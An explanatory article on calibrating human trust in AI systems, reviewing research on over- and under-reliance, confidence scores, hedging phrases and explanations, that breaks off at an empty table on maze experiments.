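# Designing AI systems that users trust appropriately, and setting goals for that trust

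## What calibrated trust is

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

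People now make the same two mistakes with chatbots, coding assistants and diagnostic aids: they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. How often they make each one depends partly on the AI and partly on the product around it, including the confidence it displays, the explanations it offers and when it offers them.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Earlier writers had variously treated trust as a belief, a willingness or an act. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, the observable behaviour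 of using the system's output.

Trust in an AI system and reliance on it differ often enough to matter. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI and points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that people use the system well.

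Reliability is how often the system is right on a given kind of task under given conditions. It can vary widely between tasks. For example, a chatbot may be nearly always right about grammar but wrong about tax law a third of the time. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, measured as the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting correct outputs, measured as the share of correct outputs that the user rejects.

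Not all researchers count over-reliance this way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts it only when the humans had the right answer first and gave it up. By this measure, the AI misled teams 1.7% of the time, while the teams missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to help them. Ignoring good advice was the more common mistake in this study, so people can trust AI too little as well as too much.

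Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's reliability, both overall and from case to case. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, stresses that calibration is a relation between trust and capability, so no level of trust is good or bad by itself. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a condition from the automation literature, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Someone who trusts a medical chatbot because of its hospital-blue colour scheme may happen to trust it the right amount, but will have no reason to trust it less when the next version is worse.

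### Why matching averages is not enough

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Two users each accept 80 answers, so both accept answers as often as the AI is right.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 95% |

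Both users accept answers at an overall rate that matches the system's accuracy, but A lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and B has a good deal of it. A accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, as would happen if A ignored the content and accepted four in five answers at random.

How much this harms the users' results depends on what they do after rejecting an answer. If they then work out the question themselves and are right half the time, A ends up with 64 + 10 = 74 right answers and B with 76 + 10 = 86. Accepting everything would have given 80, so A's scepticism does harm even though it matches the AI's error rate exactly. A would do better than accepting everything only by getting more than 80% of the rejected questions right without help.

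Lee and See use "calibration" for the overall match between a person's trust and a system's capability, and "resolution" for how finely that trust separates different levels of capability. "Specificity" is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment. For example, a programmer whose trust is highly specific might let a coding assistant write tests but not access the database.

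People find it hard to use what they know about an adviser's general quality to adjust individual decisions. When Joshua Zonca and colleagues had 89 people work with seven artificial advisers, participants had this difficulty and also gave their own judgement too much weight, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*. The university compares this to accepting that an expert knows more on average but making an exception for the current case a little too often.

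### From the screen to the outcome

A design choice affects outcomes through a series of steps. The user forms an impression of the system's reliability from what they see. That impression influences their trust, trust and other factors lead them to rely on the system, and that reliance leads to an outcome. Lee and See's model has roughly this structure. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work.

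Visible cues are often a poor guide to reliability. Lee and See cite research in which websites seemed more credible when they showed a street address and photographs of the organisation, though neither has any obvious bearing on how well a site works. An AI's stated confidence is another such cue. *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on how people interpret an AI's confidence, found that participants started out believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. They revised that belief with practice, though not all of them learned to.

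A model's internal confidence can be a good guide to whether its answer is right and still not reach the user. A model is well calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be right. This is a property of the model, and users can still misjudge a well-calibrated model badly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with people's estimates, using models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants saw an answer and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The paper scored both people and models by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5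 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored about 0.75 to 0.78 and the participants 0.59 to 0.60.

The two-user problem also applies to models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. It simulates a model with an AUC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

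Trust can differ from perceived reliability because people weigh evidence about a system unevenly. According to the studies that Lee and See review, trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. When a system starts badly and then improves, people continue to trust it less than its later performance warrants.

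Reliance also depends on influences other than trust. One is self-confidence. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city reduced their reliance on it more than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Another is workload. People caught almost all automation failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed failures when they had other tasks too. An operator who trusts the automation may also lack the time to switch it on.

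Sensible reliance does not guarantee a good outcome. A user who is right to accept answers from a system that is correct 95% of the time will still sometimes get a wrong one. Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the user has a better one. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, participants got better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. However, their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the subject knowledge. Across those experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

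Users update their beliefs about a system from the outcomes they see. Someone who avoids the system learns little about it, so low trust tends to stay low. Users who trust it highly may check it less and miss occasional faults, so their trust can keep growing.

### When the AI is usually wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, created a situation in which the fluency of an AI's answer was almost no evidence that it was right. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

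The gap was widest in the second experiment, where people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, by writing "I don't know" or something equivalent, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In the other experiments, people without the AI declined 17% to 36% when no money was at stake, and people with it declined 1% to 6%. It made little difference whether participants had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically. Pooled over all the conditions without money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone.

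Three of the experiments included conditions that paid 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. These conditions tested whether participants borrowed the AI's guesses only because a wrong guess otherwise cost nothing. In Study 3, which reminded participants of the terms at every question, people with the AI still declined only 8% of the time, against 41% without it, and their accuracy was 16%, against 27%. If both percentages are out of all six questions, people with the AI lost about 6 cents a question and people without it about half a cent. Payment did make people with access to the AI consult it less and answer more accurately, so their deference was not fixed.

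These figures don't estimate how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading models, which were often right on five of the six. It remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually good. The researchers also did not establish that trust caused the drop in "I don't know" answers. Participants may have trusted the AI, or seeing an answer on the screen may have made it feel easier to commit to one. If the second explanation is right, a warning that lowers trust would leave much of the problem in place.

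### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the evidence behind trust under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its track record and its reliability on the task. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, an accuracy figure is performance information, an explanation of why it marked a shadow is process information, and a notice that its makers built it for adult patients is purpose information.

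People infer one basis for trust from another, guessing how a system works from its results or guessing its results from how it works. Trust tends to be steady when it has several bases and can collapse quickly when it has only one. People also acquire these bases in different orders. A new user has no track record to go on but may have read what the system is for. In one study that Lee and See cite, a written description was enough to give operators high initial trust in a system's purpose.

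The evidence available to a user also depends on the system's role. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) distinguishes cooperation from delegation. In cooperation, the system advises, and the user follows or rejects each piece of advice. In delegation, the system acts largely on its own, and the user has to accept or reject it as a whole. Lee and See had already noted that a user can watch an advisory system without relying on it, but can observe a system that acts only by letting it act. An operator who goes back to manual control after a failure never sees the system improve, which may be why trust often fails to recover fully. Users of everyday software face the same difficulty with AI agents, which carry out tasks for them.

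### Attempts to calibrate trust

Wischnewski and colleagues also surveyed the experiments that tried to calibrate trust. Their search ended on November 22, 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the survey covers research on earlier systems. They found over 1,000 papers and kept 96. A paper had to be peer-reviewed, report quantitative data from human subjects, and compare people's trust with what the system could do. A study showing only that explanations raised trust did not qualify, because whether the rise was appropriate depends on how good the system was. The last requirement excluded various health papers that aimed only to increase trust, leaving only two medical papers.

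The 96 papers contained 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Few recruited experts, even for tasks that require expertise, such as baggage screening, and participants often had little at stake. This limits what a product team can learn from the results about people at work.

The survey sorts interventions along four dimensions. The first is timing. An intervention can come during use, like a confidence display, or outside it, like training beforehand or feedback afterwards. The second is whether the resulting trust is warranted. Warranted trust rests on the system's real capabilities, while unwarranted trust rests on cues that don't affect reliability, such as reputation or a human-like appearance. The third is whether the intervention adapts to the user. A static intervention is the same for everyone, while an adaptive one responds to signs that a particular user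 is relying on the system too much or too little. The fourth is the kind of information users get. Performance-oriented interventions show users how well the system does, while process-oriented ones explain how it reaches its outputs and leave users to infer its reliability.

Without aids such as confidence displays, reliability updates or explanations, people in these studies could generally tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones, but some studies found that they overrated the poor systems and underrated the good ones. Confidence displays and reliability updates improved calibration in several experiments, but sometimes added to people's workload. Explanations helped in some studies and made no difference in others.

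## Confidence scores and uncertainty in words

A confidence display shows the user an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. It can be a percentage, a band such as "high", shading on doubtful words, or a hedge such as "probably". A good estimate, read correctly, would give User A in the earlier example the discrimination they lacked.

A confidence estimate can be distorted at several points between the model and the user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model internally assigns the answer "yes" a probability of 62%, but writes "80%" when asked how confident it is. The product shows a green "high confidence" label for anything above 75%. The user takes "high" to mean about 95% and doesn't check with a pharmacist. If the internal probability was accurate, the user is treating a 38% chance of error as if it were about 5%.

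### Measuring a model's calibration

Researchers check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by collecting many answers, grouping them by confidence, and counting how many in each group are right. Here is a made-up example with 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
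| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In this example, the curve starts on the diagonal and falls further below it as confidence rises, so the model is most overconfident when its confidence is highest.

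Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *n* is the number of answers, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in group *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For the table, ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105, so the model's confidence is off by about 10 points on average. The maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst group, is 0.15. It may matter more where confident mistakes are dangerous.

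Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. The model in the table got 73 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a score of 73%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help identify which 27 were wrong. A team therefore also needs a measure of discrimination, such as the AUC described earlier.

### From internal probability to stated confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the model's confidence. Open questions are harder because many wordings can express the same answer. For those, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.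 Researchers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

These methods can disagree badly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On HLE, a set of expert questions, the model QwQ-32B got 11% right. The three estimates of its average confidence across its reasoning steps were 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61. Because a model's "internal confidence" depends partly on how a team measures it, the team has to check its chosen measure against answers it can mark right or wrong.

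Confidence scores are less reliable when the model has to state them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared ways of measuring confidence across 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Internal probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedging phrases, and finally stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25% to the answer they had picked from four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

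This ranking may not carry over to every product. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size, so leading commercial models may do better. The ranking also changed when a smaller group of models answered questions that weren't multiple choice. Hedging phrases then did slightly better than token probabilities, though both were poor, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively. In free text, token probabilities partly reflect how fluent the wording is.

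Gani and colleagues found that reasoning training did not by itself bring models' wording closer to their internal confidence, and that prompts that help ordinary models mostly failed on reasoning models. They scored how decisive the wording was on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell only from 0.83 on mathematics olympiad problems, where it got 63% right, to 0.68 on the HLE questions, where it got 6% right.

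Training a model specifically to state its confidence works much better. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the confidence it states. If the answer has a true chance *q* of being right, the average reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1 - q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. With a 70% chance of being right, for example, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.40, so bluffing costs the model reward. On factual questions, this training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely moved, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of the model's errors were strongly overconfident ones, with a stated confidence above 0.7. Afterwards 3.9% were.

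A team that can't retrain its model can still correct its confidence scores. For example, if past answers scored at 95% were right only 80% of the time, the team can display 80% instead. Nizri and colleagues corrected the scores of two small prediction models with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.089 to 0.008 for a model forecasting rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for one predicting loan repayment.

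### What users read into an answer

Hedges are easier to read than percentages, but readers may take a phrase to mean a different probability than the system's record supports. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". A product team might treat "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as interchangeable, but their rates differed by 32 points. The rate for "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention confidence, was 68%. The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

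Models also use these phrases differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then fitted values for GPT-4o based on how often its answers to science questions were right when it used each expression.

| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
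|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The exact values in the right-hand column should be treated with some caution, and they don't show what GPT-4o "means" by a phrase. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same fitted value, and the zero for "likely" may come from a handful of answers. But the mismatch between the phrases' ordinary human meanings and GPT-4o's accuracy is real. When Duan and colleagues used those meanings to pick out GPT-4o's right answers on a set of school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Values fitted to the model raised it to about 0.6, but users have only the human meanings to go on. GPT-4o is an old model, so a team would need to repeat the comparison with its own model.

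Readings of hedges differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues also asked native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese to read 80 answers per language and mark the lowest and highest confidence that each answer could express. A typical range was 22 to 29 points wide, so even a single reader takes a hedge to cover a range of confidence levels. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain phrases than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. Translating an interface could therefore make the same system seem more or less reliable.

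Each language had only seven to ten readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases, and native speakers did not check all of them first, so some of the differences may come from the phrases it chose. The researchers also excluded people who gave very low ratings to phrases meant to sound certain, or very high ratings to phrases meant to sound doubtful. This removes careless readers, but it could also remove people who honestly read the phrases differently, so the true variation may be larger.

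One response is to choose hedges by how people are likely to read them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and correct that estimate using past accuracy. They then select hedges that convey the corrected level from a list and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. In tests on five models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, language models judged how confident each hedge on the list sounds. Given the gap that Duan and colleagues found, a team should test the rewritten answers on people before relying on them.

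Users also judge confidence from parts of an answer that weren't designed to convey it. Steyvers and colleagues studied this in experiments with 301 people. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers describes a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know", which the researchers call the calibration gap. They call the difference between the models' and the participants' AUC scores, given earlier, the discrimination gap.

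When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to a better chatbot would probably guess too high. The second experiment avoids this problem because it varied the explanations themselves, using three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more accurate, so length acts as an unintended signal of confidence. A model that writes more when a question is difficult could therefore raise users' confidence in exactly the answers they should check.

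### Do scores lead to better decisions?

Even a well-calibrated score that people understand may not improve their decisions. The classic demonstration is Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). The researchers asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, given eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, participants made 40 predictions, each time giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the model's. They gained 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half saw the model's confidence score in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated, and they chose cases evenly from every confidence level between 50% and 100%.

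Without confidence scores, people adopted the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. With scores, they adopted it much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. Calibrated reliance should show this pattern, which also appeared when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. But the final decisions were no more accurate with scores than without.

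Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the model's mistakes and people's. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. Overall, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so the score changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own guesses were no better than its predictions. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so the best policy based on the score alone would have been to accept every prediction. That left little room for a large benefit, though with only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

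Nizri and colleagues tested whether well-calibrated scores matter to users. In one experiment, 150 people saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided on loans before and after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. Each group saw scores from one of five methods, including the raw model, the recalibrated model, and versions of both with an extra correction.

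Recalibration alone barely changed how closely people's actions followed the scores. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured the correlation between actions and scores. If everyone shown more modest forecasts had become one point less likely to cancel, that would have been an important change in behaviour, but the correlation would have stayed the same.

The extra correction did make a difference. It comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, according to which they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The theory's formula for the felt size of a probability *p* is

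$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0.71, the value an earlier survey found for people in the US, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The correction reverses this by moving the displayed number closer to 0% or 100%. To make an 80% chance feel like 80%, the screen would have to show a little over 90%. People's actions followed recalibrated scores with this correction more closely than scores from the other methods, except in the loan experiment, where applying the same correction to the raw model's scores did about as well. The kind of score had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the model, so this is another case where reliance changed without a clear change in stated trust.

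One argument for showing such a number is that decisions depend on the probability people act on. Nizri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy. But people can follow a score more closely without deciding better, and the paper's results don't show that the corrected scores improved decisions. The displayed number would also be false if taken at face value, so someone who puts "90%" into a spreadsheet or passes it on to a colleague will be wrong by ten percentage points or more. A product that promises accurate percentages can't honestly use this correction without explaining it.

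### Hedges, bars and highlighted words

Microsoft's design guidance lists first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", as a way to reduce over-reliance. It cites an experiment from September 2023 in which 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of which were right. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two others saw hedges on half of the answers, one group in the first person and the other in an impersonal form such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like…".

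| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly changed both measures, while impersonal ones did not. People who saw the first-person version were also less willing to use the system in future. The group without AI still did best, so the hedges mainly offset harm from the AI's wrong answers.

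The hedges appeared at random, so they carried no information about whether an answer was right. They could only make people more careful in general, which can also lead people to doubt correct answers. An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and when the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a hedge with these effects helps overall only on answers that have less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal hedge, the same calculation gives about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates have wide margins of error, but they show why hedging every answer from a good system would backfire. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises testing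 them with a product's actual users.

A hedge or score for a whole answer also hides differences in reliability between its parts. A reply about food poisoning might state the symptoms correctly but get the incubation period wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. In the study, 192 people saw eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were correct. A control group saw no uncertainty information, a second group saw one bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score on each part, and a fourth saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

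| | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Score for each part of the argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

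None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) as when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). There was no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps people assumed that the unshaded words had been checked. The probability of a word is also a weak guide to truth, since a model may split probability between "often" and "commonly" but assign high probability to the words of a false claim.

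With the argument diagram, by contrast, people agreed with the AI about as often as the control group did and felt less confident in their own answers, but they checked outside sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without leaving the page. If so, people relied on the model's assessment of its own answer instead of independent evidence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also looked different and the shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence. It tests three realistic designs, and a better-calibrated model might have given other results.

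### When a score does harm

The clearest danger is an overconfident model. In the calibration example, a user who accepts all 50 answers marked 95% would expect two or three mistakes but get ten. The income experiment showed that people rely more on answers with high scores, and its participants were right to do so because that model was well calibrated. When a model is overconfident, relying on its high scores in the same way is over-reliance, and users would be safer with no score.

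Scores can also be accurate but useless because they are all high. Suppose a system is right 96% of the time and every answer scores between 94% and 98%. Users can't use the scores to find the few wrong answers, and seeing high scores every time may discourage them from looking. A single statement of the system's accuracy on this kind of task would give them nearly the same information with less to read. Before adding a score to every answer, a team can check whether the lowest-scoring tenth of answers contains a much larger share of the errors than the rest. If it does, the team might show scores only on those answers or use low scores to trigger a warning.

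A low confidence score helps little when people have no better way to get the answer, as in the income task. In the experiment Microsoft cites, people could look things up instead, and those without AI were right 74% of the time on questions where the AI was right half the time. First-person hedges helped in that experiment, and people reported searching the web more often when an answer included one (34.1% of the time, versus 23.0%).

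Access to a search engine is not enough, though. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants had one too, and none of the displays made them more accurate. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right. A display of low confidence therefore needs a next step that the user can take and that is more reliable than the doubtful answer, such as opening the relevant passage of a source or asking a pharmacist.

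## Explanations, visible reasoning and sources

Process information, such as an explanation or a reasoning summary, works less directly than a confidence score, because the user still has to work out whether the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot tells a freelancer that she owes £2,400 in tax, and explains that it subtracted an allowance from her income and applied a 20% rate. The explanation helps her judge the answer only if she knows, or can look up, whether that allowance and rate apply to her, because the chatbot could lay out an equally sensible-looking calculation with the wrong rate.

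*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's prediction. Participants answered alone, then saw the prediction, then saw an explanation of it. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve any further. General explanations of how the technology works may have even less effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, a mechanistic explanation did not significantly affect people's trust in language models or their confidence in their decisions about relying on them.

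### Explanations that raised agreement

In early experiments, people helped by an AI did better when it explained itself. But as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people copy it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

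Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

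On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, against 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even when a person rather than an algorithm had chosen the highlights. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top choice made people more likely to accept it. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so average accuracy changed little.

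Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explaining its choice raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in that set were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and became more sceptical of it.

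### Verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, finding a solution may likewise take very long, but checking one is quick.

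Perfect checking would be very valuable. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and a person who rejects its answer is right with probability *h*, the expected accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

The AI in the first section got 80 of 100 answers right, and its users could solve half of the rest, so the formula gives 90 right answers. User B, who was good but not perfect at telling right answers from wrong ones, got 86. If its answers are easy to check, even an AI that is right 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others, which was not true in the income experiment described earlier.

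Whether users can check an AI's answer from its explanation depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still can't tell whether the AI is right, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. If an AI says a maze has a way out and shows a path that crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the user needs to see the shortest path to each exit, not just a correct path to one.

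A right answer may also come with a flawed explanation. The user may then wrongly reject the answer, and even a user who doesn't still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and record whether the human-AI team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and all five teams outperformed both. In the other 24 it did not, and only three teams outperformed both. Those three also did so without explanations, when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so the difference is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

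### Costs and benefits

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. Accepting a recommendation takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking it, or doing the task alone, takes effort and is worth it only if enough depends on the answer. As a rough example, if an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, a check that catches and corrects every mistake is worth up to 10 cents of effort, but only 0.2 cents if a right answer earns 1 cent. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

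They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only its recommendation. Others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as "left, up, right" and so on. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The paper gives the effects as model coefficients. In the table, a positive number means people accepted more wrong recommendations in the condition named first.

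| Comparison | Maze size | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
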